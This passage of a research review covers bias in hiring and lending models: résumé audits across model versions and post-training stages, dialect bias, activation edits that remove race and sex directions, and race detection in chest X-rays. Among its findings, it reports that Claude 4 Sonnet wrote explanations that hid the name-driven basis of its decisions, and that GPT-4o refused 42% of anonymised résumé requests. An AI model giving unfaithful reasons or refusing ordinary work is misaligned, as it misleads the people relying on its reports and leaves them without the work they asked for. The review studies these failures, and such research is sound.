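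Nobody knows these two quantities in advance, but the researchers can put upper limits on them. After 60 models, for example, their formula gives 95% confidence that the next has at most an 11.3% chance of beating the best so far. If the best gap so far is 0.10, no model can reduce it by more than 0.10, so the expected improvement is at most 0.0113. After 1,000 models, the limit falls to about 0.001. In their experiments, the actual gains shrank much sooner, to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models.

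Laufer and colleagues found smaller benefits when they searched for a fairer model and tested it on new data. They compared up to 100 models at a time and chose the one with the smallest gap on a separate set of records. On an income dataset, choosing among random forests that differed only in their random seed reduced the gap by 0.0058 compared with the average model, and performance also improved slightly. Choosing among decision trees trained on different random samples of the data reduced the gap by 0.0453. On a smaller German credit dataset, no method produced a statistically significant reduction.

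These results are compatible with the wide spread that Hays and colleagues reported, because the difference between the best and worst of thousands of models will be larger than the improvement a developer can expect over an average one. Hays and colleagues also trained on samples of 3,000 records or fewer, and they expect less variation in the much larger datasets that lenders use.

Chance also affects which model looks best. In the random-seed search on the income data, the model that Laufer and colleagues selected had the smallest gap on new data only 29.8% of the time. On the German data, it did so 0.4% of the time, less than the 1% expected from picking one of 100 models at random. A developer can therefore search in good faith and reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so it would be unreasonable to treat that rejection alone as evidence of prejudice or carelessness.

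Failing to search is easier to criticise, at least if the developer could measure the gap, had enough data to trust the measurement and could afford to train more models. But a search that takes the label as given cannot fix a biased label, because "equally accurate" then means equally good at matching the biased label.

People may also disagree about what counts as equal performance. Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. As Black and colleagues recount, the monitor found that the model approved black applicants significantly less often than non-Hispanic white applicants. It then tried every subset of the inputs, adjusted the training settings and found several models with smaller gaps. Their performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original model's score, so the monitor considered them viable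 alternatives. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. By then the company knew about the gap and the alternatives, and the dispute was about how much accuracy it should have to risk to reduce the gap.

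## Audits that compare language models across versions and training stages

Outsiders can test a commercial language model for bias by giving it the same résumé under two names and comparing the answers, even though they usually cannot retrain the model or learn which alternatives its developers rejected. If they repeat this paired audit on successive versions, or on one model before and after post-training, they can also learn something about when a bias appeared.

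### From employers to language models

Economists developed the method to test employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces it to Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. In their 2004 paper, résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and still found a gap of 1.6 points.

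Gao and colleagues had a language model act as a hiring manager. They took 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. They showed the model one applicant at a time and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

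Most pairs say nothing about bias because both applicants get the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. Only the white-named applicant got an interview in 953 of them, and only the black-named applicant in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

That is larger than the 1.6-point gap among real employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these results lose significance after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from 2026, showed no significant gap.

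The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for sex bias, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The other two showed no significant gap, and GPT-5.4-mini was again one of them.

These averages hide many individual decisions that depended on a name. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap in favour of black names, but it gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. A gap of 3.01 points implies that the black-named applicant won about 2,180 of these and the white-named applicant about 1,460. Most of the differences cancelled out in the average, but an applicant of either race could still lose an interview because of their name.

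### How much the reversal depends on one old model

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced prejudices in its pretraining text, that later post-training pushed models towards favouring minority applicants, and that better methods then brought them closer to neutrality. They did not test this explanation. Newer models also differ from older ones in size and training text, and only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. The shift towards neutrality is clearest in OpenAI's models, but the recent GLM-5.1 still favoured black names by 1.60 points.

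Other audits of models from the same period had different results for sex. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes JobFair, a 2024 benchmark whose creators found GPT-3.5 biased against men in every industry they tested. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) presents results from a 2024 thesis on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that time. Taken together, these models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man.

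Some tests of older models therefore also found a preference for women. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for men may have depended on the wording of the question, the kind of job or the exact version of the model. No evidence here contradicts the reversal for race, but a single model is still weak evidence about a whole generation of models.

Gerszberg and colleagues also asked the models how much to pay each applicant. All except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less than men. The gap was usually under three cents in the dollar across all industries, but the largest was in consulting, where Mistral's model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. The researchers asked about hiring and pay in separate conversations, so the preference for hiring women cannot have caused the lower offers.

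A single bias for or against women would not explain both results. The models' answers about pay may reflect real salaries described in their training text. In 2024, American women working full-time earned 84 cents for each dollar paid to men. Their hiring answers may instead reflect post-training meant to prevent discrimination. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that a model may overcompensate when a question carries an obvious risk of bias, but they did not test this either.

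### Names and dialect

A model that favours black names may still discriminate against black people because of how they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested for this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). According to a later study, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models in the 2024 study produced comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but negative judgments when only dialect implied it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

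Post-training could produce this pattern if it taught a model how to respond to the word "black" without changing what the model had learned about the dialect. An audit that used only names or stated race would then make the model look fairer than it is. Hofmann and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are better evidence of how a bias can escape notice than of how current models behave.

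Later work has identified possible causes at both stages of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that the filters developers use to clean pretraining text remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training in place of human judges. The reward models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American Language than on equivalent texts in White Mainstream English. They often gave the African American Language versions lower scores, and they favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language.

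A developer could adopt such a filter or reward model to improve text quality without checking how it treats a dialect. The language model's prejudice against the dialect would then be learned behaviour that resulted from the developer's choice.

### Before and after post-training

Arcuschin and colleagues used an automated search to find hidden biases in language models' decisions on hiring, lending and university admission. All 22 sex biases they detected favoured women, and all 21 race biases favoured minority applicants. They suggest overcorrection during post-training as one possible explanation, and propose testing it by checking whether models also favour women for jobs associated with men, or by comparing a base model with its post-trained version.

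Hoffstedde and colleagues' results are relevant to the first test. The five models they studied favoured women about as strongly for finance manager and doctor jobs as for secretary and nurse jobs. This makes it less likely that the models were simply matching women to stereotypically female work, but it does not show which stage of training caused the preference.

For the second test, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models, each from a different developer. They created 760 contests between two applicants for the same job, across 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. In each contest they kept one applicant fixed and varied the other across eight identities, using names to signal race and sex and a graduation date to signal an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They ran each resulting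 pair 20 times, swapping the order of the applicants halfway through, which produced 121,600 decisions for each version of each model.

The outcome was the share of runs in which the model chose the applicant whose identity varied. In plain form, the researchers estimated:

callback rate = effects of race, sex and age + fit with the job + effect of the occupation

They measured fit by comparing the applicant's past job titles, degree and skills with those in the advertisement. To find the effect of post-training on age bias, they compared the gap between older and younger applicants in the two versions. The base models chose older applicants 2.1 points less often than younger ones, and the post-trained models 5.7 points less often:

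change = −5.7 − (−2.1) = −3.6 percentage points

Bone and colleagues write this as 3.6%, but it is a difference between two percentages, so the unit should be percentage points. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants. The largest change was in IBM's Granite 4, which went from no gap to a gap of 10 points. Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 became slightly more favourable to older applicants.

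Post-training also moved the models towards black applicants by 1.5 points and towards women by 1.1 on average, but a few unusual models account for much of this. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 chose black applicants about 7 points less often than white ones, and post-training almost eliminated the gap. The average change for race is close to zero without these two models, and the change for sex falls to 0.5 points without Nemotron Nano 3.

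Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found much larger effects for race and sex. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations, and each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants. They also compared ten of the post-trained models with their base versions. Post-training made the advantages for women and black applicants about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. The table shows how much more or less often each group received a positive response than its comparison group, both from the 20 post-trained models and from human employers in 169 earlier experiments from several countries.

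| | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black applicants | 32% less | 9% more |
| Disabled applicants | 41% less | 6% less |

The studies may disagree about race partly because Wang and colleagues stated each applicant's sex, race and disability status in a separate block of the résumé, whereas Bone and colleagues used names to signal race and sex. If post-training mostly changes how models respond to explicit mentions of race, as the dialect research suggests, a stated race should have a larger effect than a name. Applicants do not usually state their race on a résumé, so the résumés that used names are closer to what an employer's software would receive.

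### More bias, or a stronger response to everything

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, base models chose between applicants almost at random. Post-training made them respond much more strongly to education, experience, grades and skills, but also to race, sex and disability. A fivefold increase in the advantage for women could therefore mean that post-training created a preference, or that it gave an existing preference more influence over the model's choices.

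One way to separate these possibilities is to express each demographic effect in years of education. Wang and colleagues estimate how much each additional year of education raises the log of the odds that a model selects an applicant, and they estimate the effect of being a woman on the same scale. For the base models:

0.0255 / 0.0214 = 1.2 years

After post-training, the effect of being a woman was 0.1263 and the effect of a year of education was 0.0967, so the advantage was worth 1.3 years. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

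| Worth in years of education | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage for women | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Advantage for black applicants | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Penalty for disability | 1.6 | 0.9 |

By this measure, the advantages for women and black applicants barely changed, and the penalty for disability shrank. Comparing the effects with those of years of work experience gives the same pattern. The base models already had these biases, but the biases had little effect because the models' choices were so erratic.

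Wang and colleagues are still right that post-training increased the effect on applicants. A disabled applicant who loses more jobs to equally qualified applicants is worse off, even if the model has also become more sensitive to qualifications. But the small effects in base models are poor evidence that pretraining was harmless.

Bone and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its penalty for older applicants and the weight it gave to matching skills both rose by a little over 80% between the base model and the finished one, while its small preference for black applicants disappeared and its preference for women hardly changed. Post-training therefore cannot have amplified every tendency equally.

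### Applicants whom nearly every model turns down

An applicant who meets one prejudiced employer can apply elsewhere. In the 2022 field experiment on large American companies, discrimination varied widely between employers. If many employers use language models with the same bias, the applicant may face that bias wherever they apply.

Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. Ten models choosing independently at random would exclude about 1% of applicants, while ten identical models would exclude about half, because each contest has one winner and one loser.

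Most of the rise came from greater agreement about qualifications. An applicant who is less suitable than their rival should lose under every model, so exclusion in this experiment is not always unfair. The differences between groups are more worrying, because every group had the same set of qualifications. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% for the post-trained models and from 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models.

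The developers of these ten models include American, Chinese, French and Emirati organisations. Similar training data and methods seem a simpler explanation for the models' similar bias against older workers than a prejudice shared by employees at all these organisations. Bone and colleagues recommend that companies create their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public collections, and that regulators measure how similar the biases of different companies' systems are.

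### Looking for the stage responsible

The Allen Institute publishes a copy of Olmo after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Bone and colleagues ran their hiring test on each copy. The penalty for older applicants was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 9.4 after preference optimisation and 9.3 in the final model. Supervised fine-tuning therefore caused the increase in this model. It also brought the largest improvement in matching applicants to jobs, so developers could not simply skip it. They would have to find out which of the sample answers caused the problem, which no one has yet done.

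Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested a smaller version of Olmo 3 at the same four points. They asked it for stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying their gender, then used another model to identify the gender of each character. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after the final stage. If a base model wrote about women half the time, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76%.

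The increase after the first stage is uncertain, because the estimates for the three stages overlap considerably. A change in prompt format could also have affected the first comparison, because Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model the beginning of a first-person description to continue but instructed the later versions to write a story. Even so, the finished model wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would predict in all but the most male-dominated occupations.

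Occupational stereotypes persisted throughout, with secretaries and nurses still much more likely to be women than carpenters and mechanics were. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly reports that post-training generally raised the level of expertise in what the models wrote but mostly left the ranking of demographic groups unchanged.

Results also differed between the stories and the hiring decisions for the same family of models. In Bone and colleagues' test of the larger Olmo 3, post-training had almost no effect on the preference for women. Model size may contribute to the difference, but the task may too, since a model can write about more female engineers without becoming more likely to hire them.

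### The case for pretraining

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that pretraining is the main source of bias. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of sample answers that other developers had used to post-train them. They trained each base model on each set, using three random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question affects the answer.

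Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same sample answers, which suggests that the sample answers did not determine the biases. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group are close together and far from other groups. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by sample answers. Both scores are low, so neither grouping separated the models neatly, but the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

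Itzhak and colleagues' results for belief bias suggest how pretraining and post-training may interact. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Both base models scored close to zero. After their original post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the sample answers, most versions of each model still scored in the same direction. Post-training seems to have brought out a tendency whose direction depended on pretraining, as it may have done with the hiring preferences that Wang and colleagues measured.

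The studies also make different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compare models with and without post-training, while Itzhak and colleagues compare one kind of post-training with another. If most developers' sample answers push models in roughly the same direction, exchanging one set for another will change little, even though removing post-training would change a great deal. The 32 biases include stereotyping, but most do not concern how a model treats different groups of people, so the result may not apply to hiring.

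### Telling the model to ignore sex

An employer who cannot retrain a model might tell it not to discriminate. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried this in Japan, where women hold about 11% of management positions. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and submitted each one to five models under 12 male and 12 female names. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models rated women 0.162 points higher than men with identical résumés.

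The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the applicant's name and sex completely and not to infer sex from the name. Women's advantage fell by only 0.023 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Bui and colleagues had found that an explicit ban did make code-writing models use sensitive attributes less often. A developer can check whether a code-writing model complied by reading the program's list of inputs, but cannot tell from a single score what affected it.

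Removing the names worked much better, eliminating almost the entire difference. This was almost inevitable, since only the name distinguished the male and female versions of each résumé. A real résumé may also contain proxies for sex, such as a women's college or a sports team. GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy marker replaced the name.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, and a different one might have worked. Gerszberg and colleagues tried reminding models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, and asking them for reasons. Neither reliably reduced bias, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Other researchers have found such instructions unreliable in more realistic hiring prompts.

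### What the direction of the bias says about developers

Developer hostility is a poor explanation for the race results in most recent models, because a developer prejudiced against black people would have no reason to build a model that prefers them. Such a preference doesn't serve the aim of equal treatment either, since Gao and colleagues consider a bias in either direction a failure by that standard. Hostility is a somewhat more plausible explanation for the penalties against older and disabled applicants, but nothing in these audits connects those penalties with anyone's attitudes.

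The argument is weaker for sex. Human employers in the earlier experiments already favoured women slightly, so a model that favours women may be exaggerating a current pattern instead of reversing an old one. Some developers may also have wanted to favour women and minorities. An audit of outputs cannot rule this out, but a general wish to help disadvantaged groups would not explain why the same post-training made things worse for disabled applicants.

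Developers can unintentionally cause bias through their interventions. Wang and colleagues looked for an example in the 110,295 safety-related sample answers that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. The samples mentioned disability only slightly less often than sex or race. But samples advocating equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those advocating it for women or men, and 40% less common than those advocating racial equality. The people who assembled the data may not have intended this gap, and may never have counted the samples for each group.

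This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Wang and colleagues did not retrain the model on more balanced data. Gadhia and colleagues' analysis of the full collection is a reason for caution, since they found only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Neither result gives reason to expect a large increase in female characters, so a developer could have checked the data for gender imbalance and still failed to predict what the model would learn.

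The developer could have discovered the racial gap by testing the finished model. Gao and colleagues needed only about 48,000 one-word answers to measure such a gap, and a company can run the same test before each release.

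## Studies of what happens inside a model

A paired audit can show that changing a name changes a language model's decision, but not how the model reached that decision. Each layer of the model turns every word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers who have a copy of the model can record these numbers, compare them for different applicants, and alter them to see whether the decision changes.

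### Realistic details in a hiring test

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave language models a hiring test, which most passed. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and sex, and asked the models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In the four models whose internals they could examine, the racial gap in interview rates was about two percentage points or less.

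They then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no". Asking these commercial models for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that rule, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps reached 12 points. They always favoured black and female candidates, as in most audits of recent models.

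Deleting all the passages about diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size, even though its remarks about wanting "as many different voices" as possible could have explained the direction of the bias. A description of Palantir, another technology company, also produced such gaps. Nobody has explained why a careers page has this effect. A developer who ran only the simple test would have concluded that the instructions worked.

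The researchers also tested anonymised résumés, with one line added about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The models favoured applicants from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically black, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. This result alone could not prove that the models were responding to race, because colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach.

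The figures show that a bias can be absent with one prompt and large with another that an employer would consider equivalent. They are not estimates of the gap in any real company's hiring, because the test prompts lacked detailed job descriptions and covered only one field of work.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of three commercial models for keywords and had GPT-4o review the explanations. They found no mention of race or sex, even where the interview rates differed significantly. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of its explanations acknowledged the applicant's race or sex.

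In one of these pairs, the same résumé described about 20 years of technical work for the military. The model recommended an interview when the applicant was named Tamika Williams, on the grounds that the skills were transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, it recommended rejection and treated the military background as a drawback. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

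When Arcuschin and colleagues tested several models on the same résumés, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature unusually often, in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a mention does not prove that race affected the decision. In loan applications, Grok often noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. Comparing paired decisions is more reliable than reading the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning mentions race.

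### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks next tried to remove the bias from inside the four open models. To find out how each model represented race and sex, they used a separate set of invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. For race, the procedure at each layer was:

1. Average the activations for texts about white people, and do the same for texts about black people.
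2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the difference by its standard deviation, so that numbers that always vary widely do not dominate, and rescale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, *u*.
3. Calculate how far along *u* each group's average lies, and find the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model processes a new résumé, shift every activation along *u* until it reaches the midpoint.

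If *v* is the original activation and *v · u* is its position along the direction, the edited activation is:

*v′* = *v* − (*v · u* − *b*) *u*

Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (6, 6) for white people and (0, 2) for black people. The difference is (6, 4). If the standard deviations are 2 and 1, dividing by them gives (3, 4), and rescaling gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The positions of the two averages are:

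white = 6 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 8.4

black = 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6

The midpoint is 5. Now suppose a résumé produces the activation (6, 8) with a white name and (1.5, 2) with a black one. Their positions are 10 and 2.5, so the edit moves the first back by 5 and the second forward by 2.5:

(6, 8) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

(1.5, 2) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

The two versions are now identical. The edit would preserve a difference at right angles to *u*. If a stronger résumé with a white name produced (10, 5), the edit would turn it into (7, 1), which is as far from (3, 4) as (10, 5) was from (6, 8). In a real model, useful information may lie partly along *u*, and the edit then removes some of it.

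The researchers applied the edit for race and sex together, at every layer and every word. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edit also worked on the résumés that mentioned only a college, although the researchers had calculated the direction from different texts. This is good evidence that race, and not just prestige, affected those decisions.

The table shows the loss of general ability, measured by a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and the change in the share of all applicants each model would interview in the realistic test.

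| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That seems doubtful for Gemma 3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing an 11-point racial gap by raising white applicants' rate would add only 5.5 points to the overall rate, and closing the generally smaller gap between men and women would add less. The edit probably raised this model's interview rate for every group.

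The experiment shows that the models represented something closely tied to race and sex, and that this representation affected their decisions. It does not show why training produced the effect or which texts were responsible, and a developer could apply the edit without knowing either.

### Edits that fail

Other attempts have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks describe earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who reduced racial bias in two small models by about half but found that their edit worked poorly when they changed the wording of the prompt. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a race direction learned from one prediction task also reduced bias in another. But the method failed on data from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, perhaps because other inputs were strongly correlated with race. Editing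 a direction for race may leave such proxies in place, just as deleting the race column from a dataset does.

The edit can also make outputs less equal. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, asked language models to recommend films, books or games to users with identical histories who differed only in stated sex, age or race. They then suppressed the direction for sex in two models. In one of them, the internal difference between the "man" and "woman" versions shrank to about an eighth, but the difference between the recommended lists, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.359 to 0.764. The difference between the lists also rose in the other two conditions they measured. They list three more conditions with the same pattern, but those figures are estimates and add no independent evidence.

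The results may conflict because the edits differed. Karvonen and Marks found that deleting a direction could leave Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, so they moved activations to a midpoint instead. Lu and colleagues' edit may have made the recommendations less stable in general. A ranked list can also change in more ways than a yes-or-no decision. Whatever the reason, a weaker internal signal does not guarantee more equal treatment, so a developer who edits a model has to repeat the paired audit.

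Race may also affect a decision through other internal features. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* reports that moving activations along an "expertise" direction changed hiring rates in every model tested. If an early layer has already turned a name into an estimate of expertise, removing race from a later layer would leave that estimate in place.

### Tracing a bias to its training

The most informative work on where stereotypes come from uses models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 such copies. They gave each copy pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the stereotype. A score of 50% means no preference.

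In OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute, most of the preference for stereotypes appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. The preference was stronger for word pairs that appeared together more often in the training text, as one would expect if the model learned stereotypes along with other associations between words. The evidence is correlational, but the pattern held in two families of models and for most types of bias.

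Post-training changed these preferences only slightly. To see whether it had changed the internal representation, Yahia and colleagues added noise to the word for the group, which weakened the preference, and then restored a single activation to its original value. They measured how much of the preference came back:

share restored = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

If noise reduced the preference from 0.10 to 0.02 and restoring an activation raised it to 0.06, that activation restored half of the effect. Activations from the base model worked about as well in the post-trained model as its own did, and vice versa. Post-training had therefore left this part of the model largely intact.

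Post-training may preserve an association but change its influence on decisions, which would reconcile that result with the large effects of post-training on hiring. The sentence test measures the association, and a hiring test measures its effect on a decision. Wang and colleagues looked inside Olmo 3 32B before and after post-training and found almost no change in the early layers' contribution to hiring decisions. In the final layer, post-training had shifted the contribution in favour of women and black applicants and slightly against disabled applicants.

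Stereotypes have been hard to remove from models even when their sources are roughly known. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without text from Reddit. Leaving it out brought the scores for sex closer to 50% on two benchmarks but moved the scores for race in opposite directions. Training on a mixture of two text collections produced a score of 63.5% on one benchmark, higher than the 61.0% and 61.9% from training on each alone. Across ten training runs that differed only in random seed, the overall score on the other benchmark varied by 3.9 points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. These were small models, and training a much larger one that many times would be too expensive for its developer.

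Influence functions are meant to reduce the computation such searches need. They estimate how a model's output would differ if its training data had lacked a particular example. To test them in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without certain kinds of sentence, so they knew which sentences a model had learned a point of grammar or a fact from. They then counted how many of the ten examples that the influence functions ranked highest were of the right kind.

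The best result was 86%, for sentences such as "There are few cars." For words such as "himself", the result was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the result was at most 35%. Many of the other examples were indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to complete "The boy hurt himself". For a question about Paris being the capital of France, a highly ranked sentence might mention only Paris.

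Sindlinger and colleagues did not test social bias, which is probably harder to trace to particular training examples. They deliberately chose things that a model could plausibly learn from specific examples, whereas an association between women and nursing may come from millions of unremarkable sentences. Even if a developer finds influential examples, this may not help them correct the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed examples or changed their weight in training.

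### Race in medical images

A person can guess which name or college a hiring model responded to, but it is harder to guess what a model responded to in a medical image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to identify patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On chest X-rays, the models achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99.

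Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations for how the models identified race. Body-mass index alone did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55, and patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The models could still identify race after the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, which include bone. One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole. The models also identified race in images so heavily filtered that no anatomy was visible. The researchers could not isolate any feature that accounted for the result.

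Later studies partly explain how models identify a patient's race from X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that the position from which staff take an X-ray contributes substantially. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes a method for putting the differences between sets of images into words, also attributes the models' success largely to non-biological factors such as how hospitals acquire the images. Gichoya and colleagues had found similar accuracy with images from a single machine or hospital, but position could still have an effect, since staff can X-ray patients from the front or back with the same machine.

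The original X-ray result has not extended to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of race were much less accurate and transferred poorly between hospitals. The models seemed to infer race from known differences between the patient groups, but this does not establish what the X-ray models detected.

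A model that can identify race may not use it to diagnose disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes earlier work in which diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on everyday photographs, so training on diagnoses had added little or no racial information. *RadDiff*, however, describes a model that missed disease more often in Asian patients than in white patients and relied on image features unrelated to anatomy.

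*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model was significantly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones for one racial group than for another. But false positive rates differed significantly between the groups in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6.

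Both results can be true because every group shares the same cutoff. Suppose that in group A, two healthy patients score 0.2 and 0.3 and two sick patients score 0.6 and 0.7. In group B, every score is 0.2 lower. The model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one in both groups, but a cutoff of 0.45 detects both sick patients in A and only one in B. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases, as we would expect if the shared cutoff were the cause.

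The pattern persisted when the researchers trained models on racially balanced data. It even appeared when they fitted a simple classifier to the output of an untrained image network with random weights, so a model can produce the gap without learning a sophisticated representation of race. It is unclear why one group's scores are higher. Differences in patients' health, the images or the quality of the labels could all contribute. But developers can see the gap and reconsider the cutoff without knowing what in an X-ray reveals race. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test a remedy, but they cite Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting separate cutoffs for different X-ray positions.

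### How much developers can know

Developers know least about the origin of a learned behaviour. They usually cannot name the examples that produced it or reliably predict which new prompts will bring it out. Karvonen and Marks tried to predict this by looking for internal features related to race and sex in models that had passed the simple test. Models with more of these features seemed to show larger biases in realistic tests, but they studied too few models to be confident. Their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

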